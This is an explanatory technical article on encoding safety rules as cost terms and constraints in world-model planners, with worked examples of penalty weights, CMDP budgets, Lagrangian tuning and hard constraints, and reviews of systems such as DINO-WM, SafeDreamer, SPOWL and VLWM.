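# Safety Rules and Preferences as Cost Terms in World-Model Planners

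## How a world-model planner chooses actions

A world-model planner is an AI system that predicts where different courses of action would lead and picks the one with the best predicted result. The predictions come from a world model, a learned model of how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. A cost function then gives each predicted future a number, where lower is better. That number usually measures how far the future is from some goal, but an engineer can add other terms, such as one that rises when a robot arm comes close to someone's face or one that reflects a user's dislike of sudden movements. Some researchers hope to build safety rules into AI systems this way. Such a rule can only work through the way the planner chooses actions, which this section describes.

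Control engineers have used models that predict a system's next state since the 1950s, as LeCun noted in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An engineer can write down the equations for a rocket, but nobody can do this for a cluttered kitchen seen through a camera, so recent systems learn the model from recorded video and actions. Some world models predict in language. Those that control robots mostly predict in long lists of numbers, and the mechanism is easiest to see in these.

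### The planning loop

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water to a table and can take one of two routes. Each route has a task cost, which is the part of the cost that measures distance from the goal. Route A passes over an open laptop and has a task cost of 2, while Route B goes round it and has a task cost of 5. These numbers are invented, and their units don't matter. The robot chooses between the routes roughly as follows.

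1. The robot takes a camera image. An encoder, the network that turns observations into the world model's internal state, converts the image into a latent state: the list of numbers with which the model represents the situation. The encoder also converts a picture of the goal, here the cup standing on the table.
2. The planner, which is the search procedure, proposes many candidate action sequences of a fixed length. At first they are close to random.
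3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the latent state after the first action, then takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on to the end. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout.
4. The cost function gives each rollout a number.
5. The planner uses those numbers to propose better candidates, and goes through steps 3 and 4 again until it has used up its budget of rounds.
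6. The robot carries out the first action of the winning sequence, or the first few, then takes a new image and starts again.

In symbols, with $f$ for the world model, $\hat z_t$ for the predicted latent state at step $t$ and $z_g$ for the encoded goal, the planner looks for

$$a^*_{0:T-1} = \arg\min_{a_{0:T-1}} C(\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_T;\ z_g), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

In model predictive control (MPC), the system plans a short way ahead, carries out the first actions, and then plans again from the new situation.

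Two systems show what goes into the formula in practice. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, took an existing image network, DINOv2, as their encoder and left it unchanged. It divides each picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which makes a latent state of about 75,000 numbers. They trained only the predictor, on recordings of simulated tasks such as steering a ball through a maze or pushing a T-shaped block into position. The recordings carried no rewards, and for several of the tasks they showed nothing but random movements. The cost is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal image:

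$$C = \|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2.$$

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which does much the same for a real robot arm. Its predictor learned from about 62 hours of video of one type of arm and the gripper's position in each frame. The cost is again a latent distance, this time the sum of absolute differences.

In both systems the cost depends only on the last state of the rollout. All candidates in the cup example have the same number of steps, so the shorter route leaves the cup nearer the table and has a lower cost. Carrying the cup over the laptop doesn't affect the cost, because it happens in the middle of the rollout. The planner chooses Route A, since its cost of 2 is less than 5. Better predictions won't change the choice as long as the model predicts that the cup will arrive full.

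The goal can also be a written instruction. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the same loop but predicted future states in the internal space of a network that matches videos to text. The cost is the negative similarity between the predicted future and the instruction. Because the task enters only through the cost, the world model did not have to change from one instruction to the next.

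### Searching for a low-cost plan

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so no planner can try them all. Most of these systems use the cross-entropy method. The planner keeps a bell curve over action sequences, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. In each round it draws a batch of sequences from the curve, rolls them all out and keeps the $K$ with the lowest cost. Calling that set $\mathcal{E}$, it then moves the curve to fit them:

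$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{E}} a, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{E}} (a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top.$$

The planner draws the next batch of action sequences from the new curve. According to Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, the released planner for DINO-WM draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps the best 30, which comes to 9,000 rollouts for one plan. They also found that extra rounds can lower the predicted cost while the plan itself gets worse.

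In the cup example, the first batch sends the cup all over the room. Most of the lowest-cost sequences head straight for the table, so the curve shifts towards them, and after a few rounds nearly every sample passes over the laptop. If the planner checks a rule only after the search has finished, it will find thirty variations on Route A and perhaps no example of Route B. For the search to end up on Route B, the rule has to affect, from early on, how the planner ranks candidates or which ones it draws.

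The version of the algorithm in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) returns the final mean as its plan, and so do the released planners that Tian and colleagues tested. The mean is an average of good plans, and the planner may never have scored it. If half of the best sequences pass to the left of a laptop and half to the right, their average goes over the laptop. Later rounds usually settle on one side, so this is probably rare, but a rule applied only to the samples doesn't strictly cover the plan that the robot carries out.

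The main alternative is gradient-based search. If the world model and the cost are both differentiable, the planner can compute how the cost would change with a small change in each action, and adjust every action a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. This should need far fewer rollouts. It did badly in the DINO-WM experiments, though: Zhou and colleagues report success in 22% of maze problems against 80% for the cross-entropy method, and in 28% of block-pushing problems against 86%. One plausible reason is that latent distance can have many local minima, as *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) points out. A yes-or-no rule would make things harder still. Its value stays the same under a small change of plan, except right at the boundary, so there is no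 slope to follow. The cross-entropy method needs only a number for each candidate and can take a rule in any form.

Those success rates are for plans that the simulated agent carried out from start to finish without replanning. With replanning, the cross-entropy method's success rate rose from 80% to 98% in the maze, and from 74% to 96% in a task where the agent has to find the door between two rooms. Replanning helps because each new image corrects errors in the model's last prediction. However, it does not help with errors that the robot can't undo, such as tipping water onto a laptop.

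### LeCun's proposed architecture

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC each have a single cost term. LeCun's 2022 position paper, which reports no experiments, describes a larger design with many terms, some of them permanent. LeCun later co-authored DINO-WM.

The world model in this design does the job already described. An actor module proposes action sequences and searches for the cheapest. The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed, and measures how bad a state is right now. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and low battery, but also for social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary for general readers, adds "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" to the list. The other part is the critic, a trained network that estimates the cost of a predicted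 future. Both parts are weighted sums:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

with $IC_i$ for the intrinsic terms and $TC_j$ for the terms of the critic.

The system stores each state in memory with its intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to make its output for a past state, $TC(s_\tau)$, match the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, $IC(s_{\tau+\delta})$. In the simplest version, it minimises $\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\|^2$. If an intrinsic term registers water on electronics at the moment it happens, a critic with enough experience of spills would give a high cost to a cup tilting above a laptop before any water has left the cup. The planner then needn't look so far ahead. However, the critic's cost is a learned estimate and can be wrong, even though the intrinsic term is fixed.

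The last module is the configurator, which adjusts all the others to the task at hand. Among other things, it sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so that the system can pursue different subgoals at different times. This is in some tension with the fixed intrinsic cost. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but even a permanent term has no effect if the configurator sets its weight to zero. He partly anticipates the problem by proposing that the configurator change the intrinsic cost only through simple reweighting, because more complex changes could make the system's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". That phrase is an early form of his claim that guardrail terms can make AI safe. Even with this restriction, the protection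 depends on the configurator as well as on the guardrail.

### Planners, policies and the place for a rule

Most robot-learning systems instead use a policy, a network that maps observations such as images directly to actions, with no rollout and no comparison of alternatives. Zhou and colleagues object that such a network must, by the end of training, already contain the solution to every task it will meet. *Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that a new constraint such as "no left turns" is hard to add to a navigation policy after training.

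Planning can also work better than a fine-tuned policy on some tasks. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the planner picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, against 15% for Octo, a policy fine-tuned on the same robot recordings. These samples are small, with ten trials per task in each of two laboratories. Li and colleagues' planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and images, while ten fine-tuned policies averaged 22%. Its task was easier in one respect, because it only had to choose among twelve movements retrieved from demonstrations.

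Policies act faster than planners. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds of computation for every action, and Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for one plan, with a smaller search than the released planner runs. LeCun's design therefore includes both a planner and a policy. It plans when a task is new, then trains the policy to imitate the plans so that it can act quickly the next time. The policy uses neither the world model nor the cost when it acts, so a guardrail in the cost can affect those actions only indirectly, through what the policy learned by imitating plans that respected the guardrail.

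When the system does plan, a separate cost seems the obvious place for a rule, and almost all of these systems already have one. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) observe that people wrote the cost by hand after training in every deployed world model of this type. Someone who wants the robot to keep cups away from laptops can therefore add a term without retraining anything, and keep that term when the goal changes from the table to the sink. This separation may not last. Hu and colleagues propose reading the cost out of the predictor's own training objective, which scores a whole action sequence against the goal in one pass. Their method completed 63% of a set of simulated manipulation tasks from a written instruction alone, compared with 31% for the hand-written distance with a goal image. However, it skips the rollout, so there would be no intermediate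 states for checking a rule about what happens along the way.

Bar and colleagues wrote such a rule into the cost explicitly. Their formula adds a large penalty for any action outside a permitted set and another for any predicted state outside a safe set. Their example of the second is "never explore the edge of the cliff". Their experiments tested only the limits on actions. For instance, the planner had to move forward for five steps before turning, or turn for three steps before moving forward. It met every constraint, and in two of the three cases it ended up about as close to the goal position as it did without the constraint. But the experimenters enforced the constraints by setting the forbidden movements to zero, which requires neither a prediction nor a cost term. The V-JEPA 2 team similarly restricted what the planner could sample by limiting each movement of the arm to about 13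 centimetres.

"Don't carry the cup over the laptop" is a rule about states, and it is harder to write because none of the thousands of numbers in a latent state stands for "above the laptop". A goal is easier to specify because a photograph of it can go through the same encoder as the camera image, giving the planner a single point to aim for. A prohibition covers a whole region of latent states, with cups and laptops in many arrangements, so no single photograph can specify it. The planner needs a way to translate between the latent state and the terms of the rule. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), for example, uses a small extra network to estimate geometric properties from the latent state. When a task has clear rules, the planner can add those estimates to its goal distance.

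## Penalty weights, cost budgets and hard constraints

Suppose an engineer can tell from a predicted latent state whether the cup is above the laptop. Each rollout then has a safety cost, which measures how far it violates the rule. The safety cost is 1 for Route A and 0 for Route B. The engineer must still choose how to combine these numbers with the task costs of 2 and 5. The engineer can multiply the safety cost by a weight and add it to the task cost, cap the robot's average safety cost, or forbid every plan that breaks the rule. These options can lead to quite different behaviour, even when the safety cost is perfectly accurate.

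### A fixed penalty weight

The simplest option is a weighted sum,

$$C = C_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Route A now costs $2 + \lambda$ and Route B costs 5, so Route A wins whenever $\lambda$ is below 3. With $\lambda = 2$, Route A costs 4 and the robot carries the cup over the laptop. With $\lambda = 4$, Route A costs 6 and the robot goes round.

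With a weight of $\lambda = 4$, the planner will accept up to 4 extra units of task cost to avoid one unit of safety cost, so whether the robot respects the rule depends on how much task cost the detour adds. If a chair left in the way raises the task cost of Route B to 7, a weight of 4 is no longer enough and the robot goes back to carrying water over the laptop.

The right weight also depends on the units of the task cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but the weight must be multiplied by the same constant to produce that behaviour. This is awkward for world-model planners, because latent distances have no natural units and a model update can rescale them.

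If the penalty weight is large enough, even a tiny predicted risk outweighs the whole task, and a learned safety cost is rarely exactly zero. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some idea of how narrow the usable range of weights can be. It tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest tested weight at which agents still earned more than 75% of the reward they earned with no penalty was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. These agents don't plan with a world model, but they face the same trade-off between reward and safety cost.

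### A budget on expected safety cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, starts from a limit instead of a weight. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a task cost for every step. A CMDP adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$ for every step and a cost budget $d$. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

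$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

"Policy" here means any rule for choosing actions, including a planner, which is broader than its meaning in the last section. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all possible outcomes under that policy. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ make later costs count for less. Most papers maximise a reward where this formula minimises a task cost, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.

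A budget doesn't depend on the length of the detour or the units of the task cost, but it limits only an average. If carrying the cup over the laptop has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, the robot may do it in one run out of twenty. The solution to the CMDP is to deliberately take Route A in 5% of runs. Always taking Route B has a task cost of 5, while this mix lowers the average to $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 5 = 4.85$ and still meets the budget.

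The damage can also vary a great deal from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can keep taking an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or stop. With a limit of 5 on every episode, the agent does exactly 5 units of damage each time. With a limit of $c$ on the average, the best policy continues with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. For $c = 5$, that probability is 5/6, so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage and about 13% exceed 10.

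Discounting loosens a budget further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a violation at step 200 counts 0.13 times as much as one at the start. For a rule about spilling water on laptops, there seems to be no good reason to give later spills less weight. Stooke and colleagues used undiscounted costs in their experiments, which had fixed-length episodes.

### Tuning the weight from observed violations

A planner or a learning algorithm that can only minimise a single number can still work towards a budget, by adjusting the penalty weight until the average safety cost is about right. The weight is then a Lagrange multiplier, and the usual update is

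$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the safety cost observed in recent runs and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. When the robot exceeds its budget, $J_c - d$ is positive and the weight goes up. When the robot stays under budget, the weight comes down, though never below zero.

In the cup example, let $\lambda$ start at 0, with $\eta = 1$ and $d = 0.05$, and update it after every run. The robot first takes Route A, and each run incurs a cost of 1 and raises the weight by 0.95. After four runs the weight is 3.8, above the threshold of 3, so the robot switches to Route B. Each run on Route B lowers the weight by 0.05, until it falls below 3 and the robot takes Route A again. From then on the robot goes over the laptop once in every twenty runs. The update reaches the frequency set by $d$ without anyone working out the threshold, but this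 takes four initial violations and further ones to maintain.

It also never settles on a weight that would work if kept fixed. With any fixed weight below 3, the robot always goes over the laptop, and with any weight above 3 it never does. At exactly 3 the routes tie, and the weight doesn't make the planner choose Route A one time in twenty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. In its example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The agent could do this by choosing at random between the two available moves at each step. But any fixed weighting of the places makes it spend too little time in at least one of them, unless all three have equal weight, in which case every behaviour scores the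 same.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) claims that tuning the multiplier is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy given unlimited data, because CMDPs have a "zero duality gap". This means that the best value under the budget equals the best value obtainable by tuning the multiplier. That is true in the cup example: at $\lambda = 3$, both routes have a value of 4.85 once the allowance for the budget is subtracted. But the guarantee fails in ties like this one, because tuning can match the best value without finding the optimal policy.

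Calvo-Fullana's team therefore keeps updating the weight while the system is in use and gives the policy the current weight as an extra input. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement, provided that some policy meets them all by a margin.

The update has a practical weakness too. The weight reflects the accumulated total of past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Stooke and colleagues saw safety costs swing up and down in most of their simulated tasks. Their remedy comes from control engineering:

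$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current violation, $I$ is its running total (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how strongly the penalty weight responds to each. The $K_P$ term responds immediately, and the $K_D$ term responds before the cost reaches the limit. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the $K_P$ term removed most of the swings while rewards stayed high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the weight then jumped between extremes and rewards fell.

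Researchers are still working on overshoot. *CSPO* (2026) scales each correction by how sensitive the safety cost is to a change in the policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with weights that vary from state to state. Such weights would let a robot be stricter near a laptop than elsewhere, but the paper notes that learning them with a network makes the swings worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that none of these methods is a hard safety filter, since a policy may break the rule while the weight is still adapting.

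The source of $J_c$ also matters for a world-model planner, which could tune the weight on the costs it already predicts or on real ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that errors in a critic's cost estimates were enough to prevent the agent from learning safe behaviour when those estimates were also used to set the weight. Tuning on the real cost of each training episode worked, but it requires the robot, or a good simulation of it, to commit the violations.

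### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes a plan from consideration, however low its task cost. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set, the set of latent states that count as violating the rule, the planner solves

$$\min_{a_{0:T-1}} C_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat z_t \notin \mathcal{F} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The constraint then rules out Route A whether Route B's cost is 7 or 700, just as an infinite penalty weight would. But the constraint applies to predicted states, so the planner can still choose a plan that leads to a spill if the model wrongly predicts that the cup will miss the laptop.

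A hard limit can also apply to a running total, such as the number of seconds that a robot may spend in a crowded corridor. *Saute RL* (2022) does this by making the remaining budget part of the state. The remaining budget $b_t$ starts at $d$ and changes at each step according to

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) summarises an approach in which the agent earns its normal reward while its remaining cost budget is at or above zero, and a reward of minus infinity when the budget is below zero.

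Tracking the remaining budget is particularly important under model predictive control, because otherwise each new plan starts with a full budget. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) calculate in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that if a planner looks three steps ahead and allows a cost of 1 per plan, a robot could accumulate about 70 violations in a 200-step episode without any single plan exceeding its limit.

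### Averages, chances, tails and worst cases

Constraints range from a budget on the average cost to a ban on every violation. Three hypothetical robots spill water at the same average cost of 0.05 per run, but in different ways. The first loses a few drops in every run, at a cost of 0.05. The second has a spill of cost 1 in one run out of twenty. The third is almost always dry, but in one run out of a thousand it destroys a rack of equipment, at a cost of 50.

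| Robot | Average cost | Chance of any violation | Average over the worst 1% of runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops in every run | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Spill in 1 run of 20 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Disaster in 1 run of 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 5 | 50 |

All three robots meet a budget of 0.05. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation during a run, favours the third robot. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a tail-risk measure that averages over the worst runs, favours the first. A worst-case constraint favours the first even more strongly. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) similarly argues that averages are reasonable when very large costs are not much of a concern, and that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events but are a poor fit when the size of the damage matters.

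An average budget does give some protection against frequent violations. If every unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, then

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \ \le\ \sum_t \Pr(s_t \text{ unsafe}) \ =\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}],$$

so a budget of 0.05 keeps the chance of a violation at or below 5%. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to show that the budget is a cautious substitute for a chance constraint. It can be much too cautious. A robot that gets stuck in an unsafe place for 100 steps in one run out of a hundred has a 1% chance of violation, but an expected cost of 1.

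Checking each of these constraints requires different information. A fair sample of runs is enough to check an average, although the third robot would probably pass a hundred-run test with a perfect record. A chance constraint requires the probability of failure over the whole run, and Wachi and colleagues note that most methods either approximate it or make strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. CVaR depends on rare runs, so collecting thirty examples of the worst 1% takes about 3,000 rollouts. A worst-case constraint requires a trustworthy bound on everything that could happen, and no plan passes if that bound is too loose.

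Many world-model planners can't distinguish a plan's average cost from its tail or worst-case cost. DINO-WM, for example, predicts a single future for each plan, so all three are the same number. Distinguishing them requires a model that predicts several possible futures with believable probabilities.

Chance constraints have nevertheless been used to train policies for real robots. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation under limits of this general kind, then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay below a bound that depends on estimation errors and the number of rollouts. However, the proof requires more rollouts for policies with more parameters, and they acknowledge that their robot experiments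 did not meet all of the proof's assumptions.

### When no plan satisfies the rule

Now suppose someone opens a second laptop on Route B. Both routes break the rule, and an infinite penalty gives both an infinite cost, so the planner can't choose between a brief pass over the edge of one laptop and a long pass over the middle of the other. An engineer has to decide in advance what the planner should do in this case.

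When no plan satisfies the safety constraints, a planner can ignore the task and pick the plan with the lowest safety cost, hand control to a fallback policy, or stop. Stopping works for a robot holding a cup but not for a drone in the air or a car in fast traffic. The same problem arises in training. When no update satisfies the safety condition of Mestres and colleagues, their method drops the task objective and takes a step that reduces the violation.

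A planner that samples its candidates will often find no safe plan in a batch, even when one exists. In the first round of the cross-entropy method, nearly every sample might pass over the laptop. If the planner rejected those, it would have little or nothing from which to build the next batch. Ranking them by safety cost instead moves the search towards the edge of the laptop and then past it.

Rules can also conflict with each other in the same way. In a weighted sum, enough small violations always outweigh a large one. If hitting a person has a weight of 100 and passing over a laptop has a weight of 4, the planner will choose to hit one person over passing over 26 laptops. A CMDP can give each rule its own budget and multiplier, which prevents this tradeoff as long as the robot can meet all the budgets together. If it can't, the budgets alone don't determine which rule the robot should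 break.

Under a strict ranking, the planner first minimises violations of the most important rule, then uses the second rule to choose among the remaining plans, and considers the task last. Predicted costs are rarely exactly equal, so each level needs a tolerance within which plans count as tied. Without one, a difference of 0.0001 in the first rule's cost would settle the choice before the planner considered the second rule.

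### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, put several of these ideas into one world-model planner. It is no longer new, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, still chose it as their representative defence at the planning stage. Its world model predicts a reward and a safety cost for every latent state. At each step, the planner samples 500 action sequences, rolls them out for 15 steps and estimates the safety cost of each over a whole episode:

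$$\hat J_c = \frac{L}{H} \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \hat c(\hat z_t),$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon and $L$ is the length of the episode. A sequence counts as safe if $\hat J_c$ is below the cost limit. If there are too few safe sequences, the planner ranks all of them by safety cost alone. Once there are enough, it discards the unsafe ones and ranks the rest by reward. It repeats this for six rounds, so safety comes first throughout the search.

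The limit was 2 for tasks with camera images. Huang's team did not set it to zero because the learned cost model gives small positive values even in completely safe states, so the planner would have rejected everything. If $L$ is 1,000, the length of their test episodes, a limit of 2 allows a total predicted cost of only 0.03 over the 15 steps. A single clearly predicted collision adds 1 to that total, so the budget acts much like a hard constraint with some room for noise.

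Hazards may lie more than fifteen steps ahead, so a second version ranks the safe sequences by reward minus $\lambda$ times a critic's estimate of long-term safety cost, and tunes $\lambda$ on the actual cost of each episode. A third version uses the world model to train a policy with a Lagrangian penalty, then acts without planning, which is faster.

The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons. Touching fragile objects or entering marked areas adds to the safety cost. In five tasks with camera images, the third version, which trains a policy, earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower safety costs. On a simulated racetrack, its average cost was 0.43 and its reward 25.3, compared with 56.4 and 32.2 for DreamerV3, the system it extends. The planning versions also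 reached nearly zero cost, and planning earned more reward than the trained policy when obstacles moved.

Huang and colleagues also rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, and they use reward only to compare agents that meet the limit. But they combine all hazards into a single cost, so neither the planner nor the ranking can treat one kind of violation as worse than another.

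### Limits that change during learning

Latyshev and colleagues argue that any fixed limit on plans is hard to choose. In their experiments, a low limit kept the agent from exploring and learning, while raising it sharply increased violations. Their system, SPOWL, instead compares plans with a cautious policy that it trains using a Lagrangian penalty. It rolls that policy out in the world model and averages the predicted reward and safety cost. A plan qualifies only if its reward is at least as high as the average and its safety cost is no higher than the average. If no plan qualifies, the planner uses the policy's own action sequences. Before the robot acts, SPOWL uses critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's action, and the plan's action must be at least as good on both reward and safety cost.

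The SPOWL experiments used seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with numerical sensor readings instead of images. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode after 5 million steps of experience. TD-MPC2 is a world-model planner with no safety cost. PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy without a world model, here with a cost limit of 2 or 25.

| Task (reward / safety cost) | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 |
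|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| Point robot, push | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| Car, goal | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
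| Four-legged "Doggo", goal | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| Four-legged "Ant", goal | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

A system can exceed a clearly stated budget. With a limit of 2, PPO-Lagrangian met it only in the two tasks where it earned almost no reward. In three of the other tasks, its safety cost was higher than with a limit of 25.

SPOWL earned far more reward than SafeDreamer in every task, but it wasn't always safer. Under a cost limit of 2, each method stays within the limit in five of the seven tasks. In the button task, a strict ranking would put SafeDreamer first despite its reward of 0.1, because SPOWL's cost of 5.4 is over the limit. Whether that ranking is right depends on what a violation represents. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to SafeDreamer. Its main tests used images, and it could not start collecting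 data in the Ant task because some episodes were too short for it.

SPOWL's moving limit starts out loose, because a plan has to be about as safe as the current policy, and that policy is not safe early in training. Latyshev's team acknowledges that violations may occur in this phase. Someone who wants the robot to keep water away from laptops from the first day would still have to set a limit that doesn't depend on the current policy.

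## Critics that score plans written in language

DINO-WM gets its task cost by measuring the distance between two lists of numbers. A planner that predicts in language can't do this, because two descriptions of the same kitchen may share few words, while "the laptop is dry" and "the laptop is wet" differ by only one. It needs a critic trained to judge how well a written plan serves a written goal. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, Meta's Vision Language World Model (VLWM), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, and suggest that engineers could add safety rules to the critic's cost.

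### How VLWM plans in text

VLWM takes a short video of the present situation and a goal such as "cook tomato and eggs". It first writes an interpretation of the goal, describing the current state and the desired final state. Then it writes a plan that alternates actions with predicted state changes. In the paper's example, the action "Preheat the skillet on the stove" comes with a paragraph explaining that the skillet goes from cold to hot and that the oil will stop the eggs from sticking. These paragraphs serve the same purpose as latent states in DINO-WM. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists easy inspection as an advantage of text states, but warns that prediction errors build up over long rollouts.

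The training data came from about 180,000 instruction videos and first-person recordings. One model wrote captions for segments of each video. A large language model, Llama-4 Maverick, then turned the captions into goals, actions and state changes, and revised its draft twice. This produced about 1.2 million plans, and written reasoning problems supplied another 1.1 million.

VLWM can plan in two ways. In "system-1" mode, it writes a single plan, much as a policy would. In "system-2" mode, it writes several candidate plans with their predicted states, the critic assigns each a cost, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest cost. Only system-2 planning uses a cost, so a safety term would have no effect in system-1 mode.

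### The critic's training pairs and ranking loss

The critic is a language model with about 1 billion parameters. To train it without anyone labelling plans as good or bad, Chen and colleagues started with part of a real plan and altered it in ways that should make it better or worse. For the goal of serving a glass of water at the table, the partial plan might be "Take a glass from the cupboard. Fill it at the tap."

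| Change to the partial plan | Example | Cost should be |
|---|---|---|
| Add a valid next step | "Carry the glass to the table." | Lower than before |
| Add a step from an unrelated task | "Sand the edges of the shelf." | Higher than before |
| Shuffle the steps | "Fill the glass at the tap. Take a glass from the cupboard." | Higher than before |

Each change gives a pair of plans, a better one with cost $C_+$ and a worse one with cost $C_-$. The paper prints the training loss as

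$$\mathcal{L} = -\max(0,\ m + C_+ - C_-)^2 + \lambda\,(C_+^2 + C_-^2),$$

with a margin $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. (This $\lambda$ is a training constant and has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) The minus sign at the front looks wrong. Suppose the critic gives the better plan a cost of 0.2 and the worse plan 0.7. The squared term is then $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If the critic swaps the two costs, the squared term rises to $1.5^2 = 2.25$. With the minus sign, the swapped costs have the lower loss, so training would teach the critic to prefer the worse plan. The loss would also keep falling without limit as the mistake grew. The form that training would minimise is

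$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ m + C_+ - C_-)^2 + \lambda\,(C_+^2 + C_-^2).$$

The squared term now disappears once the worse plan's cost is at least 1 higher than the better plan's, and the small $\lambda$ term keeps costs near zero. The trained critic usually ranks plans correctly, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint rather than an error in the training code.

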